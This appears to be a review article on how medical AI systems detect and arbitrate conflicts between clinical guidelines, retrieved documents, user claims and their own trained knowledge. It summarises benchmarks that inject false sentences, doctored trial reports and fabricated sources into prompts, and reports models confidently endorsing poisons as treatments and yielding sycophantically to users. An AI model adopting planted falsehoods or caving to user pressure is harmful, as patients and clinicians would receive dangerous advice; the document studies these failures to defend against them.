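# Conflicts between clinical guidelines and model reasoning in medical AI: detection and arbitration

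## Where a medical AI's answer comes from and why its sources disagree

A medical AI system that answers clinical questions is usually built on a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to continue a passage word by word. Its answers can draw on clinical practice guidelines, which are recommendations for care that medical societies and public bodies usually publish after reviewing the evidence. They can also draw on research papers, the patient's record, the user's claims and what the model learned in training. These sources often disagree. Work on the problem divides into detection, which is noticing a disagreement, and arbitration, which is deciding which source the answer follows or that none is safe to follow.

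Suppose a parent asks whether a three-year-old with acute gastroenteritis (an infection that causes diarrhoea and vomiting) should take probiotics, live microbes taken for a health benefit. The American Gastroenterological Association (AGA) suggests against it. The European Society for Paediatric Gastroenterology, Hepatology and Nutrition (ESPGHAN) suggests any one of four named probiotic treatments. Both societies reviewed the trials systematically and graded them with the same method. If an AI system finds only one of the two documents, the parent may get a clear answer without learning that the other society gives the opposite advice.

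### How a panel turns trials into a recommendation

*AGA Clinical Practice Guidelines on the Role of Probiotics* (Su, Ko and colleagues, 2020) describes how the American advice was developed. The guideline panel first set its questions, each specifying a population, a treatment, a comparison and the outcomes that matter to patients. A separate technical team looked for systematic reviews, updated the good ones to December 2018 and did new reviews where it found none. The two groups met in May 2019 to discuss the findings. The guideline panel then wrote the recommendations alone, and a month of public comment followed in early 2020.

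The technical team rated the evidence under GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which separates the certainty of the evidence from the strength of the recommendation. Certainty is how confident reviewers are that the true effect lies close to the estimate, and they rate it high, moderate, low or very low. They lower the rating for bias in the trials, inconsistent results, imprecise estimates, signs that unfavourable trials went unpublished, and indirectness, which means that the trials studied different patients or outcomes from the ones in question. A strong recommendation implies that most patients in the situation would want the treatment, while a conditional one implies that many reasonable patients would choose differently.

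Guideline recommendations depend on values as well as evidence. In *Core GRADE 7* (Guyatt, 2025), a panel starts with evidence about what patients care about and chooses, for each outcome, the smallest difference that patients would consider important. It then weighs benefits against harms and burdens. Costs, feasibility, acceptability and equity are secondary, and matter most when the panel takes the perspective of a whole population. When the certainty of the evidence is low, the panel makes a conditional recommendation except in special circumstances.

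In the gastroenteritis case, the AGA's technical team found 89 studies of probiotics. Pooled data from the 58 that reported how long the diarrhoea lasted suggested, with low certainty, that probiotics shortened it by about 22 hours. Trials cannot determine whether that benefit is worth the price of the product. Most of the favourable studies came from India, Italy, Poland, Turkey and Pakistan, and raised one or more concerns about bias. Two large placebo-controlled trials in emergency departments, with 943 children in the United States and 827 in Canada, found no benefit. The panel argued that genetics, diet, sanitation and local germs differ too much between regions for the foreign trials to guide care in North America, and it advised against probiotics.

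ESPGHAN published its recommendations three years later, so it cannot simply have missed the two trials. It judged each strain separately, making a strong recommendation against the exact pair of strains from the Canadian trial but still suggesting *Lacticaseibacillus rhamnosus* GG, the strain in the American trial, at low certainty.

*When probiotics guidelines differ* (Preidis, Szajewska and colleagues, 2026) traces the split to choices of method. The article has unusual standing because Preidis led the AGA's technical review and Szajewska led the ESPGHAN paper. ESPGHAN required at least two randomised trials of a treatment before recommending it. The AGA excluded all open-label studies, in which participants knew what they were taking, and gave extra weight to North American data. The panels could also grade the same kind of result differently. For preterm infants, the AGA rated the evidence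 for certain combinations as moderate to high, partly because the effect was large (65% lower odds of necrotising enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease). It also noted that nearly half the placebo group in one trial had accidentally picked up the probiotic, which would have hidden some of the benefit. ESPGHAN generally gave lower ratings.

Preidis and colleagues also point out that a conditional recommendation for a treatment and a conditional recommendation against it mean nearly the same thing in practice. In both cases, the clinician should explain the uncertainty and help the family decide. The two societies therefore disagree less than they appear to. A system that stores their advice only as "recommended" and "not recommended" omits the strength of each recommendation, which makes their shared uncertainty look like a contradiction.

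### How common disagreement is

Guidelines also diverge on cardiovascular prevention, which has far larger trials behind it than probiotics do. Bredehorst, González-González and colleagues (2025), in *Recommendations for the primary prevention of atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease in primary care*, compared 26 guidelines on preventing heart attacks, strokes and related disease in people who have not yet had them. They extracted 581 recommendations and grouped those that answered the same clinical question into 124 clusters. The advice was consistent in 44 clusters, or 35%. Only four of those combined high consistency with a large body of high-level evidence.

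*Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines* (Xie and Du, 2026) cites these figures as evidence of conflict among guidelines. The figures do not show that the recommendations in the other 65% of clusters contradict one another, because Bredehorst and colleagues compared evidence level and grade as well as content. They rated 57 of the 80 inconsistent clusters as mildly inconsistent and 11, or 9% of all clusters, as highly inconsistent. One of the 11 concerned statins (cholesterol-lowering drugs) for people aged 75 and over: one guideline suggested considering them above a certain risk, and another found the evidence insufficient.

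Even mild inconsistency can change a prescription. Some guidelines start blood pressure drugs at a systolic reading of 130 and others at 140. The review classed this difference as "low" inconsistency, but a patient at 135 would get different advice. The reviewers rated 21 of the 26 guidelines "very good" for method, so poor quality does not explain the pattern. Another 136 topics appeared in only one guideline, so a search on them would find no conflict. The review covers one field of medicine, and 17 of its guidelines are North American.

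### What the model learned and what retrieval adds

A language model begins as a large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, with no medical content. In training, software feeds it passages of text, has it predict the next word, and adjusts the weights to make the correct word a little more likely. After an enormous number of repetitions, the weights hold a great deal of medical knowledge, because predicting the next word of a cardiology textbook requires it. Research papers use the term parametric knowledge for what the model can state without being given a document. This knowledge stops changing when training stops, so it can go out of date, and the model has no dependable record of which document, year or country a claim came from.

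Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) adds a library of documents. The system searches the library using the user's question and gives the passages it finds to the model along with the question. All the text the model receives before it answers is called the context. The context also includes the patient's record and the user's claims, so a guideline and a patient's mistaken belief about a drug can reach the model in the same way.

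*Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (Bergamaschi, Rajput and colleagues, 2026), a Google Research study, compared a model's answers with and without reference text. It used 3,200 patient scenarios written from *BMJ Best Practice*, a reference work that clinicians consult at the point of care, and scored how often the model's plan matched the reference. Gemini 3.8 Flash matched it 83.1% of the time from its own knowledge and 88.9% when it could pick up to five of the 354 US monographs by title and read them. It matched 92.4% of the time when given the right monograph, and 96.2% when given only the relevant section. An automated grader scored the plans, and it agreed with physicians' ratings on 89% of a 200-case sample. The cases were invented, and the study did not directly measure patients' outcomes.

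The model computes each word of its answer from both the context, which includes the retrieved text, and its weights, which hold its learned knowledge. Standard RAG does not compare the retrieved passage with what the model would have written without it, and the finished sentence does not show which source its content came from. A citation beside a sentence shows that the document was available to the model but does not prove that the document determined the sentence.

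### Two things that go by the name of model reasoning

When people speak of a guideline conflicting with "the model's reasoning", they may mean either of two quite different things.

The first is recall, as when the model states from memory that probiotics shorten diarrhoea by about a day, but the retrieved AGA guideline advises against them. The model's claim rests only on what it learned from other texts, which may be older than the guideline.

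The second is inference about the patient. Suppose the three-year-old is having chemotherapy, and the system has retrieved the ESPGHAN suggestion in favour of probiotics. A model might reply that the recommendation does not settle the matter for this child, because live microbes could be dangerous to a patient with a weakened immune system. Similarly, Su and colleagues consider it reasonable for severely ill or immunosuppressed patients to forgo probiotics for preventing *Clostridioides difficile*, a bowel infection that can follow antibiotics. The disagreement is over whether the guideline fits the patient, not over its account of the evidence, and good clinicians make this kind of judgement all the time. Bergamaschi and colleagues list several diseases at once, patient preferences and local constraints among the sound reasons for departing from a standard pathway.

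Always following the guideline over the model would be defensible when the model is only recalling facts, but harmful in the chemotherapy case, where the model is making an inference. Recall and inference are hard to tell apart because both are presented in fluent prose, and inference also relies on recalled facts (here, that live microbes can harm immunosuppressed people). But a reader can check more of an inference, including whether the record shows chemotherapy and whether the recommendation covers such children.

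### Kinds of conflict

Conflicts also differ in where the contradictory information is found. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes the usual three kinds. A context-knowledge conflict is a contradiction between the context and the model's own knowledge. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) identifies a common cause, which is new information that supersedes what the model learned. An inter-source conflict is a contradiction between two items in the context, such as the AGA and ESPGHAN documents when a search returns both. The third kind is a contradiction within the model's own knowledge. It appears when differently worded versions of one question get different answers.

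One question can involve more than one kind of conflict. *HealthContradict* (Zhang, Bornet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of whether coffee helps with weight loss. The model has learned that it does. One retrieved passage agrees and another denies it, so the second passage conflicts with both the first passage and what the model learned.

Contradictions within the model are the hardest to see. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) attributes them mainly to conflicting information in the training data, which is common in medical text. A model trained on both societies' guidance on probiotics, for example, has learned both answers. Most users ask once and see only one answer. Rephrasing the question several times and comparing the replies can reveal the contradiction.

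### Causes, and why each needs a different response

To decide how to handle a conflict, a system needs to know its cause as well as where it occurs. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (2026) sorts contradictions between texts into misinformation, inferential, temporal, granularity, perspective and ambiguity conflicts. These categories are meant for text in general, and there is no separate category for differences in country of practice or patient group, which account for many disagreements in medicine.

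Sources can disagree because one is newer than the other. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a 57-year-old man with mildly raised blood pressure and an 8.4% risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. Older US guidance recommended drugs at this blood pressure only if the risk was at least 10%, so he would have received lifestyle advice alone. In 2025 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association adopted a new risk calculator and lowered the threshold to 7.5%, so he now qualifies for medication. Following the newer guidance is right here because it replaces the old. ESPGHAN's 2023 paper is also newer than the AGA's guideline but doesn't replace it, so a rule of always choosing the latest source would favor ESPGHAN's paper for no good reason.

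**Country.** A 46-year-old woman has type 2 diabetes and a ten-year cardiovascular risk of 4.5%. US guidelines recommend a statin for people with type 2 diabetes aged 40 to 75, whatever their calculated risk. The UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) recommends routinely offering one from a risk of 10%, so she would not normally start one in the UK. Both guidelines are current and neither is mistaken, so the system has to find out where she receives her care. *GRADE guidelines 15 going from evidence to recommendation* credits Eisenberg with the old maxim "globalize the evidence, localize the decisions". *Comparison of Patients Classified as High-Risk* (Chapman, Breslin and colleagues, 2024) notes that international guidelines rely on similar evidence and still differ on whom to treat. Models tend to err toward US practice. In the Google tests, models working without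 documents scored 11.1 percentage points higher on US scenarios than on the matching international ones. Some plans mentioned NHS pathways or a 999 call while applying thresholds more typical of the United States. This is worse than an openly American answer because a British reader has less reason to doubt it.

Recommendations can seem to contradict each other when they cover different populations. The AGA suggests against probiotics for children with gastroenteritis but, in its next recommendation, suggests certain probiotics for preterm infants to prevent necrotising enterocolitis. A search for "probiotics, infant, bowel" could return both passages, and the system should use the one that matches the patient and discard the other. Matching fails when a patient belongs to two populations. Xie and Du study conflicts of this kind, which appear only in patients with several diseases.

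Guidelines can disagree because medical societies require different evidence. For irritable bowel syndrome, the AGA advises probiotics only within clinical trials. Its reviewers found 76 trials of 44 different strains or combinations, and most of the reported benefits were each based on a single trial. The British Society of Gastroenterology, as Preidis and colleagues quote it, holds that probiotics "as a group, may be an effective treatment". The AGA wants proof for each product, while the British society is willing to judge the whole class. Knowing the patient's age or address would not settle this disagreement. An AI should give both positions, with the certainty of the evidence and the strength of each recommendation, because silently picking one would hide a doubt that specialists share. Some disagreements also have more than one cause, such as the gastroenteritis dispute, which is partly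 about evidence and partly about whether children in Poland or India resemble children in Ohio.

People who accept the same estimate of benefit can still make different choices because their values differ. The AGA suggests particular probiotics to prevent *C. difficile* during a course of antibiotics, but adds that patients who care most about avoiding possible harm or cost, and little about a small risk of infection, would reasonably take none. An outpatient at low risk who declines is acting within the guideline. More searching or a better model won't settle this choice, because someone has to ask the patient what matters to them.

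**A misread source.** A model can answer wrongly even when its sources agree, because it misapplies the guideline. Bergamaschi and colleagues describe a patient with a compressed nerve in the lower back, weakness in the foot and a diminished ankle reflex. The guideline calls for an immediate MRI scan. Given only the relevant excerpt, the model ordered the scan in most runs. Given the whole guideline, it usually delayed the scan because it applied the document's rule for uncomplicated back pain of less than six weeks. This error leaves no conflict to arbitrate, though a reader could mistake it for a thoughtful, patient-specific departure from the guideline or for a clash between the guideline and the model's knowledge. The remedy is to check which patients each rule covers, or to give the model less text. This case belongs to a group of errors in which the plan delayed or downplayed a step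 that the guideline called for immediately. Such errors appeared in 1.58% of all answers with the whole guideline and 1.04% with the excerpt. Gemini 3.8 Flash both wrote the answers and sorted the errors into groups, and no clinician checked the sorting.

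## What models do with contradictory sources when nothing arbitrates

In a RAG system without an arbitration step, the model determines which source the answer follows. To study this, researchers take medical questions with known answers, add text that contradicts those answers, and measure how the replies change. Three such benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule) appeared between December 2025 and June 2026. One uses real web pages, another uses doctored trial reports, and the latest adds invented sentences to exam-style questions, but none involves patients in care.

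The most useful measure in studies of contradictory sources is the flip rate, the share of originally correct answers that become wrong after the model receives contradictory material. Some papers call it the attack success rate.

### Contradictory web pages

Zhang and colleagues built HealthContradict, the source of the coffee example, from a search-engine competition run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The organisers had picked questions that people ask online, such as whether duct tape removes warts or whether vitamin D helps with asthma. Experts had answered each question from the scientific evidence, and assessors had marked which web pages supported a yes and which a no. Zhang and colleagues paired pages that supported opposite answers and used each page only once, which gave 920 pairs on 81 questions. The pages date from 2012 to 2019 and average 2,347 words.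 Some of the contradictions in ClashEval, an earlier benchmark, came from altering drug doses in reference text, whereas real authors wrote both pages in each HealthContradict pair.

Each model could answer only yes or no, under five conditions. In one, it answered from its own knowledge, without a document. In the other four, it was instructed to answer from the text provided, which was the correct page, the incorrect page, or both in either order. "Correct" means only that the page's stance matches the experts' answer. The table gives the accuracy of GPT-4o, a general model that OpenAI released in 2024, and Meditron3-8B, a small medical model with publicly downloadable weights.

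| What the model received | GPT-4o | Meditron3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No document | 77.5% | 82.4% |
| Correct page | 97.5% | 91.1% |
| Incorrect page | 64.5% | 60.8% |
| Both, correct page first | 94.5% | 79.6% |
| Both, incorrect page first | 81.1% | 79.8% |

When the prompt included both the correct and the incorrect page, GPT-4o's accuracy depended heavily on their order. The two prompts contain the same words, so at least about 120 of the 920 answers changed only because the pages swapped places. Order made almost no difference to Meditron3-8B. GPT-4.1-mini did 4.5 points better with the correct page first, while a medical model with one billion parameters did 5.9 points better with it last. A developer therefore can't solve the problem by always putting the most trusted document first, at least not without testing the particular model. Search systems usually rank passages by relevance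 to the question, so a relevant but incorrect page can come first.

The researchers told models to answer from the text, which makes the results for a single incorrect page harder to interpret. A model that reads a wrong page and gives the wrong answer has followed the instruction, so the 64.5% reflects both instruction-following and a tendency to rely on false text. When the correct and incorrect pages are both present, the instruction doesn't explain a wrong answer, because the text supports either answer.

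The mix of questions also inflates the scores. The right answer is "no" for 73.5% of the pairs, so a program that always answered "no" would score 73.5%, only four points below GPT-4o without documents. Each model answered each question only once without a document, so the no-document baseline rests on 81 answers, many of them counted several times. Zhang and colleagues also report macro F1, which gives the yes and no questions equal weight. Always answering "no" would get a macro F1 of about 42 out of 100. GPT-4o gets 93.1 with the correct page first and 77.7 with the incorrect page first, so the imbalance does not explain the order effect.

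Zhang and colleagues measured how often an incorrect page turned a right answer into a wrong one, and found rates of 31.9% for Meditron3-8B and 58.7% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the general model on which Meditron3-8B is based. Wrong answers stayed wrong despite a correct page 38.3% and 66.5% of the time, respectively. Zhang and colleagues conclude that models fail more often by keeping to their own knowledge than by following a misleading page. But the first rate covers only questions the model answered correctly without a document, and the second covers only those it answered incorrectly. Meditron3-8B was right without a document on 82% of instances, so misleading pages spoiled about a quarter of all its answers, while keeping a wrong answer despite a correct page accounts for only about 7%.

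The coffee question shows that a page labelled "correct" may not offer good evidence. The benchmark's answer is yes, because a pooled analysis of trials found that caffeine "might promote" weight loss. But the quoted passage from the correct page is about one particular product, green coffee (made from unroasted beans), and gives no evidence that it is "known to be useful for weight loss". According to the incorrect page, coffee cannot "magically" make anyone lose weight, which many doctors would accept. Meditron3-8B leaned towards "no" when it had no document, with a probability of 0.59, and switched to "yes" when it had the correct page or both pages. Its "yes" was scored as correct, but the scoring doesn't test whether a model can tell good evidence from bad.

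### Trial reports with an impossible treatment

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) tested a much more obvious contradiction in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*. They took 203 questions from systematic reviews by Cochrane, an international network whose review standards are widely followed. Each question asks whether an outcome is higher, lower or the same when a treatment is compared with an alternative, and comes with reports of the relevant trials. The researchers had GPT-5-mini replace the treatment's name throughout the question and reports with a nonsense word such as "blirbex", a real drug with a different use, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic or illicit substance such as mustard gas. Everything else, including the patient numbers and results, stayed as published. The resulting dataset, MedCounterFact, has 809 items.

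The nine models tested ranged from Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini to small open models, and all could answer "uncertain". Mo and colleagues measured evidence adherence, the share of answers that match the experts' answer for the original treatment. For example, if the real trials found that a drug raised the cure rate, a model adheres when it concludes from the doctored version that heroin raises the cure rate. A high score is not necessarily good, because it shows that the model processed the reports as though the treatment were genuine.

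Without trial reports, the models answered "uncertain" more often for the strange treatments than for the real drugs. With the reports, their answers barely differed between the two, and their answers for heroin and bowling balls were much like those for blirbex. The researchers found no refusals. Telling the model to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane author made no difference. A sceptical prompt, which told the model to question the plausibility of each claim and lean towards "uncertain" if the evidence looked weak or implausible, had a little more effect. Even with this prompt, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model.

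The written reasoning sometimes acknowledged the problem. One model wrote that cocaine "would not be used as part of an antiretroviral therapy regimen" and questioned the article's reliability. Such acknowledgment was rare and mostly disappeared when trial reports were present. Other outputs explained the oddity away, for example by treating a SIM card as a flat, possibly absorbable material. Often the outputs expressed no doubt. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, reported that offering "ladder" to people with HIV increased the number who started treatment, and cited the trials. For toxic substances with trial reports, up to 80% of outputs gave no indication that anything was wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 classified the outputs and agreed with human labels on 90% of a 70-item sample.

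Mo and colleagues also examined how one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, represents the word "toaster". They trained a simple classifier on the model's internal representations of words to separate everyday objects from treatments. Early in the doctored reports, the classifier placed "toaster" among the objects, but after about six mentions it placed the word firmly among the treatments. Scattering the word through random sentences from other trials did not produce the same shift. A result for one word in one model is weak evidence, but it is consistent with the reasoning traces, in which ordinary knowledge appears briefly and then disappears.

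### Whether following the evidence is a fault

The models' answers are defensible because they followed the researchers' instructions. The prompt's instructions are to answer from the article summaries, and the definitions of the answer labels refer to what "the evidence shows". A reviewer who reads a trial of blirbex should report what the trial found. Most new drug names look like nonsense at first, and a model that dismissed the evidence for every unfamiliar treatment would be useless for new research. The same applies to a known drug in an unexpected role, because doctors do find new uses for old drugs. No label lets the model answer that a report cannot be genuine, since "uncertain" covers only imprecise, very weak or missing evidence.

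Mo and colleagues accept much of this defence. They say that faithfulness to the context is usually desirable and decline to prescribe how a model should respond in every case. But the defence justifies the models' choice of label better than their failure to mention the danger. The models also had to write a rationale and a full answer, where they could have summarised the trials and pointed out that mustard gas is a poison. The sceptical prompt included instructions to make just this kind of check.

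The defence that a model is being faithful to the evidence also fails when it has been given none. In one free-form test, GPT-5-mini was asked, without any trial reports, whether the nerve agent sarin improves patients' health status more than support for managing their own illness. It answered that there was no difference and described questionnaire results for both groups.

Faithfulness to a supplied guideline is hard to reconcile with safety. The 57-year-old man who qualifies for medication only under the newer US guidance needs a model that follows the new document over its older training, but the same tendency would lead the model to follow a misfiled or corrupted document. Mo and colleagues tried two remedies on two small models, of seven and eight billion parameters. In one, a second model flagged implausible evidence in advance. In the other, the model first answered from its own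 knowledge and then saw that answer beside the trial reports. Both remedies made the models slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the reports. The researchers infer that the solution probably lies in training, though their test does not show whether larger models would make better use of the warnings.

### What one false sentence does

*MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a model that would otherwise answer correctly is given a short, plausible falsehood, which neither of these experiments shows. It took 10,932 multiple-choice questions from five existing collections, many of them medical exams. For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote a true sentence supporting the correct option and a plausible false one supporting each wrong option. The researchers then ran every question alone, with one of the false sentences, and with all the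 sentences together. They tested seven models, four of them at two levels of reasoning effort (a setting that controls how much working a model does before it answers), which made 11 configurations.

Average accuracy was 71.1% on the questions alone, 38.0% with one false sentence, and 70.5% with the true and false sentences together. One false sentence overturned 51.5% of the originally correct answers, usually in favour of the option it supported. The mixed set still overturned 18.7%, so the recovery in average accuracy may overstate how well models sort true from false when they see both.

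Accuracy can stay level even when many answers change, because losses on some questions cancel gains on others. At its lowest reasoning setting, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite correctly answered 710 of every 1,000 questions without added text. The mixed sentences turned 134 of those answers wrong and 118 wrong answers right, presumably because one of the sentences supports the correct option. The total fell only 1.6 percentage points, to 694, although a quarter of the answers had changed between right and wrong. Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 49.5%, even though it lost 41.1% of the answers it had originally got right. In a clinic these would be different patients, and a better answer for one would not help another whose answer got worse. A developer who adds retrieval and checks only average accuracy will miss these changes.

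Some flips are noise. Zhou and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 twice on the same 600 questions with the same added sentences, as the baseline for two side experiments. Its accuracy without added text was 73.3% in one run and 77.3% in the other, and its flip rate with mixed sentences was 6.6% and 3.0%. Differences of a few points between models therefore mean little, but this much noise cannot explain a flip rate of 51.5%.

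A more serious concern is that some of the sentences added as false claims may not have been false. A panel of 14 clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers reviewed 89 items and judged that the original answer clearly remained the best one in 75 of them, and that the added sentence was clearly false in 65. In some of the other cases, changing the answer may have been reasonable. The panel also rated the models' responses to these items and found that 34 of the 89 were wrong, relied on the false claim and could cause serious harm. Most of the responses they saw were already failures, so this figure does not estimate how often users would be harmed.

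In both MedMisBench and HealthContradict, a false source did much more damage alone than beside a true one. A search that returns only one of two conflicting documents is therefore more dangerous than one that returns both, even though its output looks more consistent.

### Falsehoods that resemble guidelines

Zhou and colleagues varied the apparent source of each false claim. Some sentences attributed the claim to an authority, such as a guideline, a discharge note or a hospital protocol. Others attributed it to the patient or stated it as fact without a source. With a single false sentence, the flip rate was 69.5% for authority claims, 65.2% for unattributed claims and 18.5% for patients' claims.

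Unattributed claims did almost as much damage as authority claims, which cited a guideline. At medium reasoning effort, unattributed claims did more damage in GPT-5.4 (55.1% against 47.1%) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (58.2% against 49.6%). Authority claims did more damage in Gemini 3.1 Pro, which lost 94.1% of its correct answers to them at high effort. Models consistently discount what a patient believes, but they apply little or no such discount to a sentence with no source. A retrieved passage may look like this once a system has stripped out its title and date.

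The flip rate also depended on the content of the claim. It was 64.1% for invented exceptions and contraindications and 60.9% for altered numerical thresholds, against 20.9% for irrelevant clinical details. One sentence with an invented threshold endorsed metoprolol, a heart drug, in heart attacks whenever systolic blood pressure was above 90. Real guidelines consist largely of thresholds and exceptions, and they change. A false threshold can look the same as a newly revised one, so a model that rejected every number it had not learned would also reject legitimate updates.

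### More reasoning, warnings and search

More reasoning did not reliably help. The table shows the four models that Zhou and colleagues ran at two settings.

| Model and reasoning effort | Accuracy, question alone | Flip rate, one false sentence | Flip rate, true and false together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, none | 74.9% | 39.6% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.4, medium | 81.3% | 36.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, low | 70.3% | 42.6% | 9.4% |
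| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 75.6% | 39.9% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, low | 83.1% | 61.7% | 6.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, high | 83.5% | 65.0% | 8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, minimal | 71.0% | 37.5% | 18.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, medium | 77.6% | 54.0% | 19.2% |

The flip rate changed little except in Flash-Lite, which answered more questions correctly with extra reasoning but became far easier to mislead with a single false sentence. Extra reasoning may give the model more opportunity to build an argument on the false premise, but the experiment did not test this. Accuracy was also a poor guide to robustness. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate model on the plain questions, but it was also the one of these four that a single false sentence misled most often.

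Zhou and colleagues found that a warning helped somewhat. On a 600-question subset, they told three models that the added medical context might be false, outdated or misleading, and to ignore it if it conflicted with the case or with accepted knowledge. Flip rates after one false sentence fell by 10 to 14 points, to 28.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 48.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 57.4% for Qwen3.6-27B. A clinical system could hardly use this instruction as written, because a model following it would also ignore a new guideline that conflicts with its training.

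Web search had a larger effect on one model, though in a tiny sample. The researchers used the 93 hardest questions and let the models look up and check sources. Without search, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 27 questions correctly, but switched to a wrong answer on 22 of them after reading one false sentence. With search, it switched on five of 31. Flash-Lite improved less, from 18 of 23 to 11 of 27. Search gives a model a chance to find a true source that contradicts the false one, but the model still has to choose between them.

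### Users who cite fabricated sources

The false claim can also come from the user. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to shift towards a user's stated belief at the expense of accuracy. *Why LLMs Give In* (Ping, Çarık and colleagues, August 2026) examined it with five open models, 500 consumer health questions and 1.2 million trials. In half the trials, the user's first message contained both the question and a false claim. In the other half, the user disputed the model's first answer, and the researchers counted only cases in which that answer was right. The user posed as a layperson, a medical student, a nurse or a physician, and offered no evidence, one invented journal article, or an invented guideline backed by unnamed experts.

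Models adopted the false claim in 2.53% of trials when it came with the question and in 6.99% when it came as a challenge to their answer. SycEval, an earlier study that drew on the same question collection, found the opposite, as Ping and colleagues acknowledge. Challenges from a supposed physician succeeded more often than those from a layperson (9.01% against 5.05%). In half the trials, the instructions at the start of the conversation also included the verified answer as a stand-in for retrieval, so the user's claim conflicted with a trusted text in the same context. When challenged in these trials, models still adopted the false claim 6.30% of the time, compared with 7.80% without the verified answer.

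The fabricated sources made the false claim more persuasive in a first message but less persuasive in a challenge. In a first message, the rate rose from 1.99% with no source to 2.53% with one article and 3.08% with the invented guideline and experts. In a challenge, it fell from 8.69% to 6.63% and 5.67%. Ping and colleagues suggest that a model that has already answered has more room to examine the evidence. Two of the models left usable reasoning traces, in which 24.1% of sentences assessed the user and the user's sources after a challenge, compared with 18.2% after a first message.

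The wording of the challenges is another possible explanation. The user without a source ended by asking, "Are you sure about your previous answer?", while the user with a source disagreed and asked the model to reconsider. The first wording invites self-doubt, which the same traces link to giving way. When re-examining its earlier answer took up more than 40% of a trace, which was uncommon, the model adopted the false claim about 77% of the time. The invented sources may therefore explain less of the difference than they seem to. The pattern also did not hold for every model. In Qwen2.5-72B, a single fake article after the first answer raised the rate from 7.91% to 12.55%.

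These rates are far below the flip rates in MedMisBench, but the two sets of rates are not comparable. Ping and colleagues used consumer questions that the models answered correctly 90% of the time, with free-text replies. Zhou and colleagues used harder questions, a fixed list of options and a falsehood written to support one of them. Ping and colleagues also found a higher rate for questions about how common a disease is and who is at risk (16.6%) than for other subjects (1.8% to 5.5%).

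### Results from newer models

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have since replaced all the commercial models in the three benchmarks. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash are several generations old, and GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 also have successors. Later studies test newer models, but on different tasks, so they don't show whether the 51.5% flip rate has fallen.

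The newer models resist pressure from users fairly well. In *The Patient Is Always Right?*, Manoranjan, Mock and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,391 diagnostic cases and had a simulated patient insist three times on a wrong diagnosis without adding any symptoms. When the wrong diagnosis was close to the correct one, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted it in 10.7% of conversations and GPT-5.6 Luna in 15.7%. When the disease was invented, the rates were 0% and 2.8%, whereas the older Gemma-3-27B adopted invented diseases half the time. The better models were therefore sensitive to how implausible a claim was. The models in MedCounterFact mostly were not, though they received the claims as trial reports rather than from a patient.

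A model can resist the patient's belief and still abandon the right answer. GPT-5.6 Luna changed its leading diagnosis in 41.5% of the conversations about a close alternative, usually to something the patient had not suggested. In a separate test, *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering* (2026) applied increasing pressure to 20 model configurations over ten patient records. Large models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, mostly resisted but occasionally gave in.

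Models still have difficulty with conflicts between research papers. *Biomedical Evidence Conflicts* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, November 2026), by a different team from the one behind HealthContradict, presents a benchmark of 3,602 questions, each accompanied by about four study abstracts. It tested eight models, including GPT-6.1 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash. The strongest routinely scored above 85% when the abstracts agreed, when the question specified the conditions that explained a difference, or when the evidence was missing. When the findings truly opposed one another, the models' conclusions matched the reviewers' in only 4.10% to 33.85% of cases, even though the researchers had told them the type of conflict and how to handle it. In 69.16% of all failures on the benchmark, the model did not commit to a main conclusion.

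That result is partly a product of the scoring rule. Reviewers kept only the conflicts in which they thought one side had clearly better support, such as a randomised trial against a preliminary laboratory finding, and a model had to choose that side to pass. HealthContradict did not allow hedging, so it could not have revealed this habit. Some hedging deserves a low mark, because a randomised trial should usually outweigh a laboratory proxy. But one question asks how a heart hormone affects the kidney enzyme renin, and the rat studies on this conflict. A cautious answer is hardly a mistake there or in the probiotics dispute.

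When Zhang, Ma and colleagues asked models to classify the evidence, the models attributed 34.9% of the true conflicts to differences in study conditions. They also reported no conflict in 29.7% of the cases where such differences did explain the disagreement. A system that relies on the model to flag conflicts will miss many of the disagreements in its sources.

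## How reliable retrieved guidelines are compared with the model's own knowledge

Following a retrieved document over its own knowledge improves a model's answers only if the document is right more often than the model. The model's knowledge may be out of date or apply to another country. A document may be superseded or based on bad trials, and a sound one does not help if the search misses it or the model misreads it. Researchers have measured most of these failures, mostly on invented cases and exam questions, but have seldom compared them directly.

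### Whether models recognise outdated advice

Wu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing and Mitigating Medical Knowledge Drift and Conflicts in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can tell current recommendations from outdated ones. They took 195 recommendations from HIV and diabetes guidelines that were current in February 2025 and wrote a contradictory "outdated" version of each. In some versions they changed a number, such as raising the cut-off for HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over recent months) from 6.5% to 7.0%. In others they changed the treatment, the patients covered, the way of delivering care or the strength of the wording.

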